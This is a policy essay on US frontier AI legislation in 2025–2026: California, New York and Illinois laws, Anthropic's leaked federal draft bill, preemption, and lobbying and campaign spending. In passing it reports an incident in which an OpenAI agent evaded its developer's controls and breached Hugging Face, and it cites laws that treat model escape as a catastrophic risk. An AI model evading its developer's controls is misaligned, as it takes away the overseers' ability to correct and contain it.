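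New York offers a useful test of deflection, the idea that talk of catastrophe crowds out rules on present harms. Its legislature spent months on the RAISE Act, but MultiState counted several other AI laws that the state enacted in 2025, including rules for chatbots and disclosure requirements for synthetic media. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says the RAISE Act is unusual because most state AI laws and proposals deal with subjects such as bias and discrimination. New York might have passed even more laws on present harms without the RAISE Act, but concern about catastrophe clearly did not push them off its agenda.

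### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois went further than California or New York. Its state senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). State senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law.

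Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as built on the same template as the California and New York laws. Developers must disclose their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fines match New York's, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by a model can't sue under it. The law also requires confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns, and it prevents cities from writing their own AI rules.

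Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such mandate in any state. The requirement begins in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature had passed an audit requirement in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and it later removed a weaker one from SB 53. Developers that welcomed those outcomes gained only a few years' relief, because a company that serves customers nationwide must now prepare for the Illinois audit.

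The timing rules out some explanations for the Illinois law. Illinois enacted it two weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach, so that incident played no part. Amodei's essay calling for outside testing of every powerful model appeared in June, after the state senate voted. Anthropic's Mythos announcement came six weeks before the vote and may have helped the bill pass, but the idea of an audit was already two years old.

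Edly-Allen said that the law was about "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The phrase could as easily have come from advocacy groups or SB 1047 as from an Anthropic essay. Pritzker, like Hochul, gave federal inaction as a reason. He complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", Capitol News Illinois reported. Pritzker, at least, associated the industry with resisting rules rather than requesting them.

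### How much the warnings contributed

In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. No AI company sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a group concerned about the concentration of power in the AI industry. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project.

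The Center for AI Safety's role complicates any claim that executives' warnings caused the bill. The group organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Altman and Amodei signed, and its campaigning arm sponsored SB 1047 the following year. It would presumably have wanted a law even if they had refused to sign. The bill also had the support of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and President Biden's 2023 executive order had already set 10^26 operations as a threshold for federal reporting.

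So the warnings probably did not create SB 1047, but they made it easier to defend, as the Senate staff's answer to Chamber of Progress shows. Without the executives' statements, staff would have had to cite Hinton and Bengio against an industry that denied the danger, and legislators would have heard an ordinary dispute between academics and businesses. It is impossible to know how many votes this changed, but the legislature approved the bill by wide margins, so the number may have been too small to matter.

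Any effect that warnings had in New York and Illinois was mostly indirect, through California's SB 53. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and both states used it as one. To the extent that warnings helped California act, they also helped New York and Illinois do so.

### Who made the laws lighter

SB 53 became the kind of law that companies hoping to shape regulation through their warnings should want. Its text moved towards what leading developers already did, and the provisions on liability and on blocking dangerous releases disappeared. The safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted alongside their warnings gave legislators an easy alternative to stricter rules. A think-tank executive similarly told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that voluntary company policies were setting regulators'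 agenda.

But the companies that warned most were not the ones that did most to weaken the bills. Anthropic supported both California bills in their final form, although it had sought changes to SB 1047. Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, opposed SB 1047. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. These opponents complained about cost, innovation, open models and trade secrets, much like the complaints that Birhane and colleagues found in news coverage. They did not argue that AI was so dangerous that only the leading companies could be trusted with it.

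OpenAI and Google are harder to interpret because their leaders had warned of catastrophe, yet the companies opposed SB 1047. Both used the same arguments as companies that had never issued such warnings, so it is hard to see what the warnings added. They may have earned the companies goodwill that helped them weaken the bill.

Ordinary bargaining explains much of the rest. A governor with a veto can demand changes from legislators who would rather have a weak law than none. The New York Law Journal (2025) notes that Hochul regularly agrees to sign bills only if legislators promise to amend them at once, so she treated the RAISE Act as she treats other bills. Newsom had already shown that he was willing to use his veto, which gave Wiener a strong reason to stay close to the expert report. Sponsors also tend to ask for more than they expect to get, so the first draft of a bill is a poor guide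 to what a developer would otherwise have faced.

The choice of comparison therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SB 53 adds 2 units to a developer's regulatory exposure and a law like SB 1047 would have added 20. If the only alternative to SB 53 was some chance of the stricter law, the developer is better off with SB 53 if that chance was above 10%. SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature, so at one point its chance was surely higher than that.

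This calculation shows that California's debate ended well for developers, but it doesn't show that the warnings were the reason. The warnings lowered exposure only if they helped turn SB 1047 into SB 53. Most of that change came from the veto, the expert report and trade groups' opposition, all of which could have happened without any chief executive mentioning extinction. The clearest evidence of the warnings' influence is in the committee analyses, where staff used them to argue for regulation. On balance, the warnings probably raised developers' total exposure to state law, but only modestly, because the resulting laws require little of a company that already publishes its safety policies. Illinois will require more from 2028, when its audit requirement takes effect.

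## Federal bills and the draft Anthropic circulated

An act of Congress could override all three state laws. Most large developers have wanted such an act since at least 2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic had given a few congressional offices its own draft. That draft allows the closest available comparison between what a company says about catastrophe in public and what it requests in private.

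### The 2025 attempt to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband networks. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Altman had told senators in May that it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. Anthropic campaigned against it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei argued AI was progressing too fast for a ten-year ban and that such a ban could leave regulators with no active oversight. He asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead.

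A company's record of warnings did not reliably predict its position. Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement and Meta's leaders had not, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted relief from state laws. Supporters of the ban mostly cited conflicting state rules and competition with China, and neither argument depends on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The standard Amodei proposed would have required little change from Anthropic because, as he noted, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily. But the ban would have shielded Anthropic from state laws for a decade, including the Illinois audit, so by opposing it Anthropic increased its own expected exposure as well as its competitors'.

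Further attempts followed. In a post on X on 7 December 2026 (6 December in California), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent most of 2025 and 2026 on the defensive, putting substantial resources into stopping the worst proposals for federal preemption. The post appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The next major proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained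 that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July the draft became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives the most detailed comparison of that bill with Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would preempt state laws aimed at frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on subjects such as child safety.

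Amodei's June essay can't have prompted the original draft, which came out six days before Axios covered the essay in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April may have helped prompt it. The state laws probably mattered too, because they imposed requirements that a federal bill could lift. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI bill unless it also constrains regulation at the state or federal level. If so, warnings may have contributed to the federal bill indirectly, by helping California pass a law that other states copied.

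The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Like every pending bill, it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### What Anthropic gave to congressional offices

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had quietly pitched a draft bill on frontier AI to lawmakers. Politico had obtained the confidential text, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, the detailed proposal published alongside Amodei's June essay.

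A private draft is useful evidence because a company writing for a few lawmakers has less reason to worry about public reaction. But it is evidence about only one company. OpenAI, Google and Meta might have asked for much less, and no comparable text from any of them has leaked.

Anthropic's public proposals grew stricter over the year, which makes it harder to compare them with the draft. The June framework called for testing and government power to block models. Amodei's September essay added embedded evaluators, cooperation between governments and companies on the pace of AI, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. By November he had five principles for legislation, which added a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

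| | June framework | Draft leaked in October | Position in November and December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The government can block risky models | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | The government can delay or block a release on safety grounds, preferably through a set process such as a court's |
| Evaluators | Independent, with a rating and assignment system to stop companies choosing the most lenient | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Embedded in the company, with access like an employee's |
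| State laws | Preempted only if the federal rules are at least as strict | Laws on frontier AI preempted | Federal law mainly a minimum that states can exceed |

The draft was weaker than the June framework on evaluators and preemption, and it made blocking a model harder than most readers of the framework would have expected. The June details come from The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

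### Blocking a dangerous model

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny reports that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Anthropic took the draft's casualty and damage figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to define catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the risk must be "foreseeable and material," and a developer must explain how it manages such risks. The draft instead used the figures to limit when the government could intervene, and it required the risk to be imminent. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next two years poses a material risk, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the danger isn't imminent.

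It would also be hard to apply this standard to past incidents. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had evaded its developer's controls, but the breach caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have had to show that the same model was about to do something far worse.

If the department thought it could meet the threshold, it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, independent of any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored both California bills, pointed out that the text did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. According to Hashim, Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

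Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, and compared the process to how the government handles urgent workplace safety or chemical risks. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

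In June, Amodei had proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a new design until the agency certifies it, so uncertainty delays the product. Under the draft, a release would have gone ahead despite uncertainty unless the government won in court. This difference probably affects exposure more than any other between Anthropic's public and private proposals, because a delayed release can cost a frontier developer far more than an audit.

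The draft was still stricter than some existing law, such as SB 53, which requires disclosure but gives California no power to block a release. Calvin argued, however, that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. That criticism is fair, although a state seeking a suspension today would have to persuade a judge to act before anyone had been hurt, without a statute written for the purpose.

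### Evaluators

The draft required evaluators to examine a developer and its frontier models periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The developer could pay for the work as long as payment didn't depend on the result.

The draft and the June framework both had developers hire their evaluators, so payment alone doesn't make the draft weaker. The framework addressed the conflict of interest by requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic wanted a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent what it called "evaluator shopping". Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

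Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer could save money by hiring an evaluator that finds fewer problems. In an invented example, one evaluator charges $5 million and finds a serious problem in 10% of models, while another charges $3 million and finds one in 1%. If each finding delays a release at a cost of $100 million, the first evaluator costs the developer $15 million on average and the second $4 million. A developer that cares only about cost would choose the second even if both charged the same fee. The FRONTIER Act's licences would limit this competition if the government refused to license evaluators who found too little.

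Here the draft fits the capture theory well. Anthropic could have met its requirements with little change to its practices, and the safeguards missing from the draft were ones Anthropic had itself proposed. But, as Hashim concedes, the draft also had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies, and ways to deal with containment failures and automated AI research. These provisions would have added duties for every frontier developer, including Anthropic.

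### Preemption as a ceiling or a floor

A federal law can set a ceiling, which prevents states from imposing stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. That choice can determine whether the law raises or lowers a developer's exposure.

Suppose that state laws now cost a developer 2 units, and that there is an even chance that states will adopt stricter ones, raising the total to 8. The developer's exposure is the average of 2 and 8, or 5. Now Congress passes a law that costs 4:

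| Federal law | If states don't adopt stricter laws | If states do | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Ceiling | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Floor | 4 | 8 | 6 |

A developer can therefore prefer a federal ceiling even if it costs twice as much as the state laws already in force. This reasoning had some merit in October 2026, because Hashim described stronger state laws as imminent.

Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act set a ceiling on how strict state laws about frontier AI could be. They treated state laws similarly, except that the draft banned states from suspending models. The draft also gave federal officials no power to decide what counts as a safe model, so if it had passed, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said that anyone preempting state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime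 that can evolve in time". Rules that were hard to tighten would have been especially valuable to a developer that expected AI to become more dangerous and legislators to become more worried.

Anthropic said in Amodei's June proposal that preemption "should be surgical". Cimino maintained that the draft followed this principle by leaving states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and by preserving liability under state common law. Because of the last exception, people harmed by a model could still have sued for damages, which may be the largest cost a developer faces after a disaster. If Anthropic had wanted safety rules mainly as a substitute for liability, the draft would probably have removed that liability.

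Amodei's position in November was that federal law should be mainly a floor, a significant change from the draft. In the example above, replacing the ceiling with a floor raises exposure from 4 to 6.

### Anthropic's defence

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised within days to revise the text. Cimino said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He agreed that the threshold for blocking a model probably needed another look. He defended the use of courts, saying the power to halt a model was substantial and could be abused.

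His main defence was that federal policymakers had asked what the Advanced AI Framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic drafted one and shared it with a few offices. He said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legislative language.

Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Even a partial draft can become the starting point for negotiations, and congressional staff may find it easier to edit finished text from a company with technical expertise than to replace it. Mowshowitz was also troubled that Anthropic had offered such a weak text as late as September, the month Amodei told the public that AI development needed to slow down.

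Amodei's account in December went further than Cimino's. According to 凤凰网's translation, he said that some congressional offices requested the language and that he told his team to go ahead, to show that Anthropic was serious. He admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the language to look like a complete bill and that the preemption provisions were too broad. He had not read the text himself. If the company had been making a major effort to pass it, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to legislators, working on it as he had on SB 1047.

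EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* summarised this by saying that the team went beyond its intended task. The translated post is more critical of Amodei, who accepts final responsibility for the mistakes.

In October, Anthropic's spokesperson said of the text, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." In December, Amodei described it as not even a first draft, or the start of a negotiation over what a 2027 law should contain. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they could both be honest, since the spokesperson may have meant the general policies and Amodei the exact wording. But Anthropic began to call the text unimportant only after people objected to it.

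Anthropic had published most of the draft's underlying ideas months earlier, so the draft wasn't a secret reversal. That is the strongest evidence for the defence. The strongest evidence against it is that, apart from the security and research provisions, most of the identified gaps between the draft and the framework would have benefited developers, including Anthropic, whereas careless drafting should produce errors in both directions.

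Anthropic's public warnings also made the leak more damaging. Hashim and Mowshowitz could compare the draft with what Amodei had said about the danger, and a company that had never warned of catastrophe would have faced little criticism for a similar proposal. After the leak, Anthropic offered concessions on preemption and thresholds. Warnings can raise a company's regulatory exposure by making it harder to ask for weak rules, even if they never persuade a legislator.

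### Whether Anthropic feared arbitrary enforcement

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had singled it out. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic had reason to worry, since Amodei attributes some agencies' hostility towards the company partly to its support for regulation, and Mowshowitz describes the government's earlier intervention against its model Fable 5 as ad hoc.

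This fear explains several features of the draft. A company that expects officials to punish it would want them to have to prove their case to a judge who owes them no deference. It might also want to deny them the power to set standards, which they could use to exclude one company's models, and the power to license evaluators, which they could use to pick evaluators hostile to the company.

Fear of the administration explains perhaps half of what the critics disliked, but other features of the draft are harder to explain this way. The draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, even though state courts are not part of the federal executive. The instruction to consider the harm to the developer, with no matching instruction about the harm from leaving the model available, would have made justified petitions harder to win as well as arbitrary ones.

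Anthropic also had an alternative in Mowshowitz's proposal for a formal power to "take it down first and we argue about it later", followed by a quick challenge in court. That would still have protected developers from an official acting out of spite, though only after a delay. Anyone who believes Amodei's own warnings has a good reason to accept the delay, because by those warnings wrongly leaving a model available could contribute to a catastrophe, while wrongly stopping one for two weeks costs its developer two weeks of sales.

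In December, Amodei offered a different argument for involving courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion over releases never has to develop a rigorous process and may approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be stricter in practice. He acknowledged that this position could look like corporate self-interest. The argument is plausible for an agency friendly to industry, but less persuasive when the agency already wants to act and the judge is free to disregard its expertise.

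None of this separates self-protection from regulatory exposure, because arbitrary enforcement counts towards exposure like any other agency action. A company that had suffered from it would naturally try to reduce it, and a draft that reduced it would lower Anthropic's exposure whatever the company's motive.

### Who has to agree before a bill can pass

Amodei's December post also explains how he thinks AI bills become law, a view he formed while working on SB 1047. He concluded in 2024 that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. According to 凤凰网's translation, he wrote several alternative versions of the bill himself, tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and later called the governor. He says one investor made extreme, mafia-style threats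 to get Anthropic to oppose the bill completely.

Amodei gives a similar account of SB 53. He says Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, but the bill's author had to compromise until a large developer other than Anthropic was at least neutral. His account makes Anthropic look good, but it fits the record of who supported and who opposed the California bills.

If Amodei is right, companies that oppose a bill have the most power over its content. A company that has announced its support has less to bargain with, because the sponsor already has its backing. Public warnings may therefore weaken a company's ability to demand concessions, unless the company also makes clear that it will oppose bills it dislikes. Anthropic's draft suggests that a company that supports regulation can also influence it by helping to write it.

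Amodei says he read public choice economics, the field that includes Stigler's theory of regulation, to decide whether the charge of capture made sense. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that it makes almost no sense as an argument against AI regulation. His own theory gives the critics who make that argument some support. If a bill can hardly pass without a large developer's consent, developers as a group have considerable power over the result, whether or not they have warned of catastrophe.

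### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Amodei rejected a pause in his November essay. According to EconoTimes, he said in December a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he still opposed a unilateral pause by the industry. The bill therefore goes well beyond anything he has requested.

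The evidence that company warnings prompted it is mostly circumstantial. The bill appeared in the same month as Amodei's essay on slowing down, but also two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Sanders had already cited an executive's warning in 2025, when he argued that AI would destroy jobs and pointed to Amodei's forecast that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar positions. But that forecast was about unemployment, and sponsors of a ban could cite others on catastrophe, such as Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

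An introduced bill normally adds much less to exposure than an enacted law. In recent Congresses, only about 1% to 2% of introduced bills became law, and a ban on an industry's main goal has worse odds than most. If such a ban would cost a developer 500 units and has a 0.2% chance of passing, it adds 1 unit of exposure. A modest state law that costs 2 units and is certain to take effect adds twice as much.

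Because the ban would cost so much, small changes in its probability matter. If the chance rose from 0.002 to 0.01, the ban would add 5 units, more than the federal laws in the preemption example. Developers don't have to spend money complying with a bill that hasn't passed, but they must prepare for the Illinois audit now.

The bill might have more effect through narrower versions. In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei had proposed a speed limit on the same process, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A legislator who finds Amodei's reasons convincing could easily ask why the wait shouldn't be much longer.

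That proposal is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic asks only for rules it already follows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic runs a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. A statutory wait of 60 to 90 days would be at least four times as long, so Anthropic would have to change its practice, though less than competitors with no such limit.

### What the November election changed

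Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Londono (2026) then wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress had shown an appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation. But a bill still needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and the administration prefers light regulation.

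The change in probability could still be large. Suppose that before the election a moderate federal law costing 5 units had a 0.05 chance of passing and a strict one costing 15 units had almost none. If the chances are now 0.3 and 0.05, exposure to the two laws has risen from about 0.25 to 2.25 units, even if no company has said anything new. Any estimate of how much this year's warnings affected next year's laws would first need to subtract that increase.

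The threat of a veto also affects what passes. Newsom and Hochul used theirs to obtain weaker laws, and Trump could do the same. Sponsors who need the president's signature will look for a text that at least some large companies accept, which gives those companies influence over it. Anthropic is now a large company, but its support may not persuade an administration that has accused it of regulatory capture, and the consent of Meta or OpenAI might be more persuasive.

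Preemption will probably be the hardest part to settle. It had already divided Democrats by October, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who had fought the 2025 ban on state laws, published a frontier AI framework that autumn. In response, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules with a single standard. A Democratic Congress is less likely than its predecessor to agree to broad preemption, but a Republican president may insist on it.

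The election may have changed Anthropic's requests as well. Amodei's call for a federal floor appeared four weeks after the vote. He had already written in June that legislation would need to become stricter over time, so he may have planned to ask for more regardless. But he also says that Anthropic seeks the strongest bill it thinks can pass, and after 3 November a stronger bill could pass. In December he said he would personally help promote strong rules in the states and in Congress in the coming months. He was unsure whether Anthropic would write bill text again, and said it might instead offer lawmakers an informal framework for their own bills.

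## What the companies asked for and what they spent

Anthropic's draft bill became public only because someone leaked it. Most of what companies tell legislators stays private, and the public record consists mainly of quarterly lobbying reports, campaign spending and letters that companies choose to sign. The letters are better evidence than the lobbying reports of whether companies that warn of catastrophe also ask for rules that would prevent it, because they contain the companies' positions and the reports list only spending.

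### What a lobbying report leaves out

An organisation that lobbies Congress or federal agencies must file a quarterly report of its total lobbying spending, the subjects and bills discussed, the bodies contacted and the names of its lobbyists. The form has no field for whether the organisation supported or opposed a bill. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, for example, lists the GUARD Act, which concerns children's use of chatbots, but describes the lobbying only as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which does not show whether Anthropic wanted the bill to pass.

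The spending total also covers every issue a company lobbies on. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* notes that lobbyists don't have to itemise their income by issue, so nobody outside a company can tell how much it spent on safety rules and how much on taxes. Some work is left out of the total. For example, Forbes Tate Partners advises a defence start-up on its AI messaging but isn't registered to lobby for it, so those fees stay private.

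Federal reports don't cover state lobbying either. That is a serious gap here, because the only American laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI came from states. A company could report little lobbying in Washington and still have lobbied hard over SB 1047 in Sacramento.

Adding up the reports can also count some money twice. Outside lobbying firms register separately for each client, as Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid did for Anthropic, and report their own fees. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own total should already include these fees. Double counting may be why the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gave Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 as $1.1 million, when the company had reported $840,000.

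### Federal lobbying by six companies

The 2026 figures in this table come from two analyses by Issue One, a political reform group. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers the first quarter, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second. The early 2025 figures for Meta and OpenAI come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The other figures for that quarter are calculated from the changes Issue One reported.

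| Company | Jan–Mar 2025 ($ million) | Jan–Mar 2026 ($ million) | Apr–Jun 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet | slightly under 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | slightly under 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | about 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the three quarters between, Anthropic reported spending $920,000, $1.01 million and $840,000, according to LegiList. Meta spent $5.8 million in each of the second and third quarters of 2025, and in the third quarter Google spent $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) lists totals for the whole of 2025 of $26.29 million for Meta, $13.10 million for Alphabet, $9.36 million for Microsoft and $4.9 million for Nvidia. It reports that Meta spent more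 than any other company in any industry.

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put Google's lobbying spending at $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026, well below the $5.3 million Issue One reported for its parent, Alphabet. Several Google entities file their own reports, so the lower figure may cover only one of them.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, the latest period reported, and was again the biggest spender among large technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million.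 POGO probably added fees from outside firms. If so, its growth rate is more useful than its total.

Meta spends the most on lobbying, though its leaders have said the least about catastrophe. This doesn't show that quieter companies lobby more, because Meta also has to defend its social media and advertising businesses. Anthropic sells little besides AI, and its lobbying spending rose more than fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. That increase at first seems to support the view that a company issues warnings and then pays to shape the resulting rules.

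But Anthropic was also in two disputes with the government. Axios reported that the subjects Anthropic raised in early 2026 included Defense Department procurement, "supply chain risk" and acceptable use, which were central to its dispute with the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company. Anthropic's report for that quarter lists Commerce and the Treasury among the bodies it contacted, while the previous report lists neither. A company in that position would have hired lobbyists even if it had never warned of anything.

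Lobbying on AI has also spread far beyond the companies that build it. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), as summarised in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), found that 3,570 federal lobbyists reported working on AI issues in 2025. That was 26% of all registered federal lobbyists and 168% more than in 2022. Of the 100 organisations with the most such lobbyists, 91 were corporations or corporate trade groups. Some of them want stricter rules. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and has been pressing the government to protect copyright from AI companies.

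### The bills that Anthropic and OpenAI named

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) named three numbered bills. They concerned children's safety online, the future of the economy, and export controls combined with distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Its report for the second quarter named twelve:

- Export controls and chips: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.
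- Jobs and the economy: the Workforce Transparency Act, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act.
- Defence, intelligence and infrastructure: two bills on military AI, the annual intelligence bill and the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act.
- Children: the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act.

The most relevant proposal, the Great American AI Act, is not listed. It was a draft without a bill number that June, but Anthropic did name another measure that had no number. The same report has a catch-all line, "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", that would cover any conversation about the draft. Neither report contains the word "preemption", although according to Amodei, Anthropic was fighting it at the time.

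OpenAI's reports cover more immediate business concerns. Axios summarised the subjects of its second-quarter report as copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. The deflection theory predicts that a company will resist rules on the products it already sells, and copyright is a large potential cost for a company that trains on other people's work. The report doesn't show what position OpenAI took, but in its March 2025 submission to the White House, the company asked the government to protect AI companies' right to train on copyrighted material.

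### Rival election groups

Companies and their executives put far more money into the 2026 midterms than into lobbying. Quartz (2026) reported that the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest AI political group is Leading the Future. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had spent more than $24 million on primaries. Its main opponent, Public First Action, had raised $80 million and spent $20 million. Issue One (2025) reported that Meta funded its own groups, including one for California. Moore put those groups'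 funds at $65 million.
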